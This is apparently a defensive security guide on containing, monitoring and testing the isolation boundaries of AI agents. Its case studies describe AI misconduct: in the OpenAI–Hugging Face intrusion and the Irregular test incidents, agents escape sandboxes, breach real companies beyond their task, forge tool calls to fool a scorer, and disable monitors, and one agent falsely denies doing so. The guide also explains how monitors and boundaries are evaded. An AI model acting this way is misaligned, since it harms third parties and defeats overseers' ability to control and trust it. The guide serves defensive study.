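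A blocked conversation returns an error, and the operator's software must then stop sending actions and not retry automatically. The alert includes a field showing whether OpenAI has registered a block, but this doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. Actions completed before the block remain in effect. If the support agent has already placed a draft refund in the queue, for example, the retailer has to find and withdraw it. The reason for an alert may be blank, so the retailer needs its own records to investigate.

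### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI set time limits for responding to alarms about its own models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something suspicious. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule's best feature is that the teams are expected to pause when in doubt, without waiting for proof of an attack.

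Together, the two limits allow 60 minutes before a pause. The published times for human intruders and for the AI-driven attack that Sysdig recorded show when that would be too late.

| Event | Time from first access | Pause after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest data theft, ReliaQuest, 2025 | 6 minutes | 54 minutes late |
| Average breakout, CrowdStrike, 2025 | 29 minutes | 31 minutes late |
| Average breakout, ReliaQuest, 2025 | 34 minutes | 26 minutes late |
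| First use of a stolen cloud key, Sysdig case | Almost 63 minutes | Less than 3 minutes early |
| Slow end of the fastest quarter of data thefts, Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | 72 minutes | 12 minutes early |

The table makes the rule look faster than it is, because the first 30 minutes start when monitoring detects something, not when the hostile act happens. For training runs of its most advanced models and internal coding agents, OpenAI checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work. NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. An agent that misbehaved just after a check could then have 90 minutes before a pause, which is too slow for every row in the table. In the loss model, an average response time of 60 minutes gives a loss of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for 10 minutes.

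These are upper limits, and OpenAI has been faster in practice. In September 2026, a model in training used name lookups to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Those 18 minutes cover only the time until the review began, so they don't show how long it took to stop the activity.

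OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. No independent group has published a check of this result. OpenAI built the monitors after studying the incident, which makes the replay an easier test than an unfamiliar attack. Even so, the monitors could have taken many times longer and still given a useful warning.

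The rule would also have helped inside OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents there read 956 stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after an alert. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before that. AISI had a similar problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, AISI stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection.

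An hour is therefore a reasonable limit when an agent has to get through several barriers before it can do serious harm, but a poor one when it already has access to something valuable. The support agent's boundary limits the damage in an hour to 20 draft refunds of $100 each, or $2,000 if staff approve them all. An agent that can delete a database could cause a disaster in the same time.

The rule also depends on people answering the page. Without automatic shutdown, the agent keeps running if nobody does. In its August technical report, OpenAI said it was still working on software to end an evaluation if nobody responds within a short time, and on tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once.

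### Monitoring an isolated agent

Endpoint detection software monitors the programs, files and connections on each computer, but it can't monitor those inside a virtual machine such as Claude Cowork's. An operator can restore some of this visibility in several ways.

| Remedy | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export the agent's event logs | Past actions | Arrives after the fact |
| Install a sensor inside the virtual machine | Programs and files, live | An agent with administrator rights may disable it |
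| Record tool calls outside the machine | Each requested action, live | Shows the command but not everything it does |
| Monitor traffic at the proxy or firewall | Each connection, live | Misses harm that stays inside the machine |

For Cowork, Anthropic combines log exports with proxies that apply network and file rules to tool calls. For the support agent, the last two remedies in the table are probably enough. Each virtual machine lasts only a few minutes and holds one customer's attachments, so the retailer doesn't need to see every program inside it as long as it sees everything that tries to leave. A coding agent that works in one machine for days also needs a sensor inside that machine.

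The agent must not be able to change its own monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened an internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One suppressed security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. The other removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied removing it. No attacker was involved in either case. An operator can prevent both failures by keeping alerts and monitoring code under an account that the agent can't use, and by treating it as an alarm when a monitor stops reporting.

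### Decoys and tripwires

The decoys that Bianco recommends, such as fake passwords, work as tripwires because no legitimate task uses them. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research systems, along with automatic probes that regularly check whether its controls still work.

Alarms from decoys can be much more reliable than those from a general monitor. Suppose half of the larger retailer's hijacked runs try a decoy password, and one in 100,000 legitimate runs does so by mistake. The retailer would then get one true alarm every 20 days and one false alarm every 10 days, so one alarm in three would be true. But the decoy would miss the other half of the hijacked runs, so the retailer can't rely on it alone.

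More decoys make an early warning more likely. If an agent finds four fake passwords next to one real one and tries them in random order, it uses a fake one first 80% of the time. Software then has to cancel the agent's access before the next attempt, which may be only a second away. Removing the real password is better still, but the operator may not know it is there.

The alarm should go off when an agent uses a decoy, not when it reads one. An agent that searches a whole folder for a customer's name will open the fake password file along with everything else, but its task never calls for trying the password. An agent may try a credential it finds without any attacker involved, as the PocketOS agent did with a real token, but software should stop the run in either case.

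A narrow boundary leaves few places for decoys, but a decoy there can be especially informative. The retailer can put a fake password in the virtual machine where the support agent opens attachments. That machine has no network access, so nothing running inside it should be able to try the password anywhere. If someone tries it, the retailer knows that data has left the machine and the boundary has failed.

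## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker was involved. Both companies published detailed accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also sent investigators to OpenAI, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The case helps compare containment with detection because the same agents ran into both defences at two companies.

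The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking, which left only the boundary and the monitoring to limit the agents.

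### The boundary OpenAI intended

OpenAI gave each run its own container, which had no direct internet connection, and controlled the network separately. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal package service on Artifactory, a commercial product, and gave the agents a shared credential for it. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

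All the runs shared the package service, Artifactory, which could connect to the internet to fetch packages. The agents used it to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so OpenAI was relying on it for a separation it doesn't provide.

OpenAI's outbound controls kept the direct route to the internet closed. On 9 July they blocked a connection attempt by an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and the agent then went through the package service instead. A list of the agents' direct connections would have looked safe, much as the retailer's three permitted connections did, even though one of them led to a backup server.

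### From the first warning to containment

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the package service | – |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | OpenAI investigated an alert and let the run continue |
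| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI investigated a second alert, found the break-in and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | – | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents had caused it |
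| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping runs |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked the two cases, told Hugging Face and contained the activity |

The staff who investigated on 27 June traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A network scan probably looks less alarming when it comes from an agent whose job is to attack software, although this agent was supposed to attack only its assigned target.

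After the second alert, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route by which agents had become administrators, and restricted the requests they could send. It kept the package service, and the rebuilt version went online early on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through it 47 hours later. Most of that time passed before the large ExploitGym runs started. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the repaired boundary may have lasted only three hours after those agents started working.

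For several days the two companies investigated the same incident without knowing it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This means OpenAI's monitoring didn't identify the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

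### Fast actions in a slow campaign

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the passage quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That period lasted 6,466 minutes, so the average rate was

17,600 ÷ 6,466 = 2.7 actions a minute

The pace varied a lot. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 1,135 actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July, when the rate averaged about 5.3 a minute. Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and counted only the actions it could recover, so the true total is probably higher. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

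The important steps were much further apart.

| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | First theft of Hugging Face credentials, 11 July | 76.5 hours |
| First theft of credentials | First command run on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| First command | Access to another group of servers | About 8 hours |
| First theft of credentials | Last action that Hugging Face recovered, 13 July | 57.6 hours |
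| First internet access after the rebuild | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | OpenAI began stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI therefore had more than three days to stop the agents between their first connection to the internet and their first theft from Hugging Face. Even a slow security team could have done so if it had received an alert. OpenAI took about 11.7 days from the first connection to stop the first run, and 98% of that time passed before an alert arrived. Faster decisions on 19 July would still have come six days too late to protect Hugging Face.

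The agents took eight hours to reach another group of servers, more than 16 times the average breakout time that CrowdStrike measured for criminals in 2025. They tried many things quickly, but they also had to find each weakness, build a way to use it and share the result. An operator can't estimate how much time there is to respond just from how many actions an agent takes per minute.

At OpenAI on 19 July, the agents had far broader access and needed much less time. Less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software. They then took control of the machine running the package service and created a new administrator account. One agent also solved its assigned challenge three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

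### What the agents were trying to achieve

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the other agents.

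Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had discovered a way to produce the correct answer to any task within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they had.

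So the attack on Hugging Face was probably useless even for cheating. An operator predicting targets from what the agents stood to gain would have had no reason to list Hugging Face.

The test also gave the agents a reason to look for other methods. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were thus about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a solved one. Removing any impossible tasks would have lowered the probability of an attack without any new security measures.

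In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. A 100-fold reduction would still leave 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board. A single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. With this many agents, containment is still necessary even if each one is unlikely to attack.

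Some agents also tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found forged tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where the recorded command differed from the one the machine ran. The forgeries they found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the same transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the forged calls in the investigators' transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record.

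The three researchers who investigated had only six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't examine how well the company's safeguards worked or what repairs it planned. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are more reliable than their impressions of how the agents reasoned, because the counts depend less on that model's judgement.

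### Inside Hugging Face

The agents entered through the part of Hugging Face that processes datasets uploaded by users. They eventually ran code on 41 of its production workers, the programs that do this processing. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator access on multiple clusters (groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together).

The credential that mattered most belonged to an internal service that connects to Hugging Face's clusters, and the company had given it full administrator rights on all of them. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's own admission that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere" (Delinea sells software for controlling such credentials). The agents had administrator rights on two clusters within one second of obtaining this credential, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials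 and Overbroad Grants*. OpenAI's account differs slightly, listing administrator-level access to one cluster and the creation of a highly privileged container in another.

The agents also found a key to Hugging Face's private network. They used it to connect an outside machine, which got them past the firewall rules protecting the company's source code, and downloaded four private code repositories. The rules worked as Hugging Face had configured them, but they treated anyone with the key as an insider. According to trackr.live, nearly every step after the first break-in relied on credentials or permissions that the system was built to accept.

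Narrow permissions stopped some agents. One running on GPT-5.6 Sol took over a worker and obtained the temporary credentials of the machine it ran on. Those credentials let the agent read information about that machine and the worker's container, but Hugging Face's system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The research model's agents got further from similar starting points because they found credentials with broader rights, which worked across segments.

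Other barriers helped less. Hugging Face's website rejected some agents as bots because they connected from an OpenAI server, so those agents looked for other routes. Agents also changed a private code repository and proposed the change for review, but nobody merged it into the product. Hugging Face checked its published software and found it clean. It also found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

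The agents' restraint also limited the damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that every potentially destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud account was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. An attacker with the same access could have deleted the systems, so the actual damage was much smaller than the blast radius.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

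Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, discovered the compromise by linking several weak signals. But according to Delinea, Hugging Face's system connected the signals correctly and then failed to escalate them. The security training organisation SANS adds that the early probing produced low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for escalation.

Thousands of failed actions should be easier to notice together than one at a time. An alarm that counted refused requests across the whole system, like the retailer's refund counter, might have gone off sooner. Simple searches of the logs would have missed some of the traffic because the agents sent disguised commands through public services, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

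The weekend timing probably made the intrusion worse. The agents stole the first credentials early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face shut them out on Monday. Hugging Face later announced that serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response had been slower at weekends.

The attack had weakened before that. At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. Neither company has claimed this as a defensive success. The intrusion continued without the coordinators, and the remaining agents copied the private source code early on Monday.

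The agents rebuilt their access when defenders blocked a path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face therefore closed the original flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also introduced stricter admission controls, the rules that determine which containers a cluster may start. The lack of one such rule had let the agents start a container with access to the whole machine it ran on.

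### Where the defences failed

Containment failed in several places, although many accounts treat the incident as a failure at one shared service. The evidence for those accounts is strong, because the direct route to the internet stayed closed and the agents repeatedly got out through the package service. But agents also took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and in May some used the web cache as a second way out. Material also survived from one run to the next. On 19 July, agents in a new run found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to become administrators again.

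A stricter package service would probably have removed the easiest routes. If a separate process had filled the service with approved packages in advance, it wouldn't have needed an internet connection. A fresh read-only copy for each run would have left the agents nowhere to write messages. Runs would have started more slowly, and some tasks would have failed for lack of a package, but these seem like small drawbacks for a test of hacking ability with the safety filters off.

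Others argue that detection worked but nobody decided to stop the agents. This describes 27 June well and also fits Hugging Face, where software made the right connection but nobody acted on it in time. It doesn't fit 8 to 19 July, when OpenAI received no alert for eleven and a half days while its agents reached the internet, took over virtual machines and regained administrator rights on the package service. The alert that finally came concerned a separate break-in to OpenAI's own network.

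OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made this claim in hindsight, about monitors it had expanded after studying the attack. If the claim is right, the team would have had time to act before the breach.

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the runs. Staff had seen agents using the message board in May and again on 27 June, but OpenAI says that even in early July the importance of this wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for responding. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses this weakness more directly than the monitors do, because it calls for teams to pause when in doubt.

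OpenAI's most avoidable mistake was probably resuming the evaluations on 7 July with the package service still in place. By then it knew that agents had gained administrator rights on the service, and responders had linked the service to communication between runs, so it did not need faster detection at that point. Keeping the tests paused until it had removed or replaced the service would very likely have prevented the attack on Hugging Face four days later.

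### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down six containers the agents had created, disabled 311 sections of the package service that they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. It blocked ExploitGym from running. It also required every workload in that research environment to run inside a small virtual machine, and at first denied all outgoing connections. It then removed the package service from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

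JFrog, which makes the package service, has fixed flaws that the agents exploited. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites release notes that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The fixes protect JFrog's other customers from these flaws, but a new flaw could open the same route wherever a shared service connects isolated agents to the internet.

OpenAI's new design assumes that an attacker will compromise some part of the system. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox and a separate set surrounds the cluster, so a flaw in one shouldn't let an attacker through both. Neither the agents nor the services they use should be able to change these controls. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may stop an evaluation or isolate a system, which would have helped on 27 June.

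The most dangerous workloads can no longer have direct or indirect internet access, but some may still use a service that supplies cached web content. The exception makes sense for tasks that need web pages, though it leaves a shared service on the boundary. OpenAI will have to test that service as thoroughly as the firewall, because agents misused its web cache in May.

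## Testing that the boundary holds

The retailer has to test its boundary to know whether it holds, because the support agent's daily work looks the same whether or not the firewall blocks payroll. In July 2026, several AI developers discovered that a boundary they had relied on for months had been open.

### Internet access that nobody had checked

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In its exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

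In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. One fictional target had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

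Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Two days later it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped its cyber evaluations, and by the following day it had found three cases. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic first dated the earliest case to April, but in August it found transcripts that its first search had missed, including a fourth case from January. The boundary had therefore been open, at least some of the time, for about six months. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem. That objection seems fair, since Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

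Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that Google disclosed the cases only after a newspaper asked, and argued that they had caused no harm. Even if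 the breaches were harmless, the boundary failed, and the next model might not stop.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | No internet access | No internet access | No internet access |
| True | Open internet access | Open internet access | Open internet access |
| From first known case to discovery | About six months | Meta gave no dates | Two to three months |
| How the company found out | Reviewed old transcripts | Apparently from Irregular, in late July | From Irregular, in late July |

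The companies don't fully agree on what went wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three cases. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular hasn't given the total number of incidents. Sabin's source says the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards. If so, testers had no shared description of the boundary, and one who found an open connection might have assumed it was intended. Irregular does argue that some realistic tests need internet access.

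### Why thousands of runs didn't reveal the problem

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At a rate of one in 10,000, someone who carefully watched 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no incidents (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would have to watch about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single web request from inside the test machine would have revealed the open connection.

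The prompts also made the fault harder to find. Because Claude had been told that it had no internet access, it tended to explain away evidence that it was online and keep going. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An operator can also tell the agent to stop and report it if a connection works when it shouldn't.

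Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

### Five tests for the support agent

Anthropic's advice covers the connection test in this table. The other four tests are suggestions for the retailer, and all the time limits are examples.

| Test | The boundary passes if | A pass can't show |
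|---|---|---|
| Try every forbidden connection from inside the sandbox | Every attempt fails, permitted connections work, and the log records both | Whether an attacker could get out through a permitted service or an unknown flaw |
| Recalculate direct and onward reach after each change | The result matches the approved list | Links missing from the map, such as a shared password |
| Plant a harmless marker and try to get it out | The marker appears nowhere outside the run except in the protected logs | Whether data could leave by a route nobody tried |
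| Cancel a token and time the effect | Every service rejects it within 5 seconds | Whether the agent holds another credential that nobody listed |
| Rehearse a shutdown at night or on a weekend | Software stops the run within 10 seconds and a person answers within 15 minutes | How staff would judge a weaker, more ambiguous alarm |

For the connection test, the retailer should use an environment built exactly like a real run, with the same tokens. Under the finished policy, the order lookup may contact only the order database, and the refund drafter only the refund queue. The message reader and the virtual machine for attachments may contact none of the 40 services, because the ticket system hands them each message. That leaves

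39 + 39 + 40 + 40 = 158 forbidden connections

At one attempt a second, the test takes less than three minutes. If each service runs on its own machine, trying all 65,535 ports on every machine would take about 10.4 million attempts, or nearly three hours at 1,000 a second. The retailer can run the short test after every change and the full port scan overnight.

The test also has to attempt name lookups and connections to the cloud metadata service and to outside websites, both by name and by numeric address. It should repeat each attempt over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because administrators sometimes write rules only for the older one. An attempt can also fail because the target is switched off, so the tester should confirm from a permitted machine that it is running.

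Checking the permitted connections also matters for safety. In two of Anthropic's cases, Claude turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved.

Recalculating reach means recounting direct and onward connections whenever any service changes, even one the agent never uses. The connection test can't replace this because it covers only the links that start at the agent.

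The marker can be a unique string of text in a test attachment. The tester follows instructions that an attacker might plant, by uploading the string, hiding it in a name lookup, saving it in a cache, or writing it in the order-number field of the reader's form. The tester then looks for the string on an outside server set up for the test, in the refund queue, and in the next ticket's environment. The order-number field needs particular attention because, if it accepts any text instead of only digits, planted instructions can pass through it to later steps.

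To time a cancellation, the tester uses the token to send each service one harmless request a second, cancels the token, and notes when each service last accepted it. The result is the longest time any service kept accepting the token after it was cancelled. The tester should also try a copy of the token from another machine, as a thief would. This test matters more for long-lived credentials, such as the proxy's key for the model host, than for the refund drafter's permission, which lasts only 30 seconds. Cline cancelled the wrong publishing token, and would have discovered the mistake by sending one such request with the token it meant to cancel.

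The shutdown rehearsal should start with a test run taking a forbidden action, rather than with a call to the security team, because detection often takes longest. In AISI's July incident, the evaluation had started three days before the alert, according to OpenAI. A rehearsal that began with the alert would have measured the hour that containment took but missed the delay of up to three days before it. In another rehearsal, the person on call should deliberately not answer, to check that the software then takes the planned step.

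### How boundaries decay

A boundary that passes every test may be open two months later. An engineer might add an exception during an urgent repair and forget to remove it, or a shared service might gain a new function that every connected agent can then use.

Several harmless changes can also combine into a dangerous one. If the refund queue's server starts sending nightly copies to a backup server, and another team later connects the backup server to payroll, the agent gains a path to payroll.

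The world outside the test can also change. Irregular points out that somebody may register a real website under a name that a test uses for a fictional company, so it now recommends reviewing each scenario before every run, even if nobody has edited it.

Anthropic's training environments show how quickly faults can build up. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and ways to cheat. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Most of the flagged problems weren't holes in an isolation boundary, so the 10% figure isn't an estimate of how often boundaries fail.

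The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Sending a harmless test phrase that should trigger the classifiers through every route to the model, including the contractors', would probably have exposed the gap.

A simple model shows how often to test. Suppose the retailer makes five relevant changes a week, and each has a 1% chance of opening an unintended path. A new opening then appears every 20 weeks on average. If openings appear at random at a rate of λ per week, and a test every T weeks finds and closes all of them, the share of time with an undiscovered opening is

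1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

With λ = 0.05, this gives:

| Time between tests | Share of time with an undiscovered opening |
|---|---|
| One year | 64% |
| Three months | 26% |
| One week | 2.5% |
| One day | 0.4% |

If an attacker arrives at a random moment and finds any opening that exists, then q, the boundary's failure rate in the loss model, is at least this share. At a q of about 26%, the retailer's boundary did no better than a 10-minute response. So with quarterly tests, the retailer could lose the boundary's whole advantage over detection. The 1% is a guess, but the retailer can replace it with its own figure after counting the openings found in its first few months of tests.

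### Using AI systems to test continuously

Software can run the connection test every day, but it only tries the routes someone has listed. An AI system can also look for routes nobody thought of. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may run thousands of times, and each run gives the model another chance to find a flaw.

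Zvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, criticises the developers for not doing this before they left models unsupervised. The advice is good for finding subtle flaws, but Irregular's connection was open, so a model could use it without escaping. A test inside a second sandbox could have missed the open connection, because the outer sandbox would have blocked the internet whether or not the inner one did. The retailer therefore also needs to run the plain connection test in the real environment.

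Watching a model do ordinary tasks tests a boundary less well than telling the model to escape. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would make the same boundary look safer, because the newer model would try to cross it less often.

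Published results from automated testing are encouraging but incomplete. Anthropic's monitors searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic doesn't say how many misconfigurations there were or how long they had existed. It also uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, which could stop a change from creating an opening.

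Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents in Irregular's exercises. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A boundary test should therefore pass or fail on whether a connection opened, regardless of the model's account of it.

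An automated search can miss things, as Anthropic's first review did. In its second review, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. An operator can plant known faults to measure how much a tester misses. If an AI tester finds 18 of 20 deliberately opened connections, it probably misses around a tenth of similar openings, though it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

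### A scorecard for the support agent

The retailer can record the results on a short scorecard, with example readings here.

| Measure | Latest reading | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Services within direct reach | 2 | 2 |
| Services within onward reach | 0 | 0 |
| Credentials present | 2 tokens and the decoy password | The same |
| Longest token life | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time to stop, by software | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
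| Time until a person answers, at the weekend | 11 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Last connection test | This morning, after the latest change | One day old, and never older than the latest change |

The two services are the order database and the refund queue. The log collector and the proxy to the model host need their own line in the full record, because an attacker could try to misuse them too.

Every scorecard entry has to come from a test rather than the written policy. A scorecard based on the design of Irregular's exercises would have wrongly shown no internet access for the whole six months.

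The retailer should check each reading against its own limit rather than average them into one grade. If someone connects the refund queue's server to a backup server that reaches everything else, onward reach rises from 0 to 38 while every other reading stays the same. An average would hide most of that change. When a reading exceeds its limit, new tickets should go to staff until someone fixes the fault and repeats the test.
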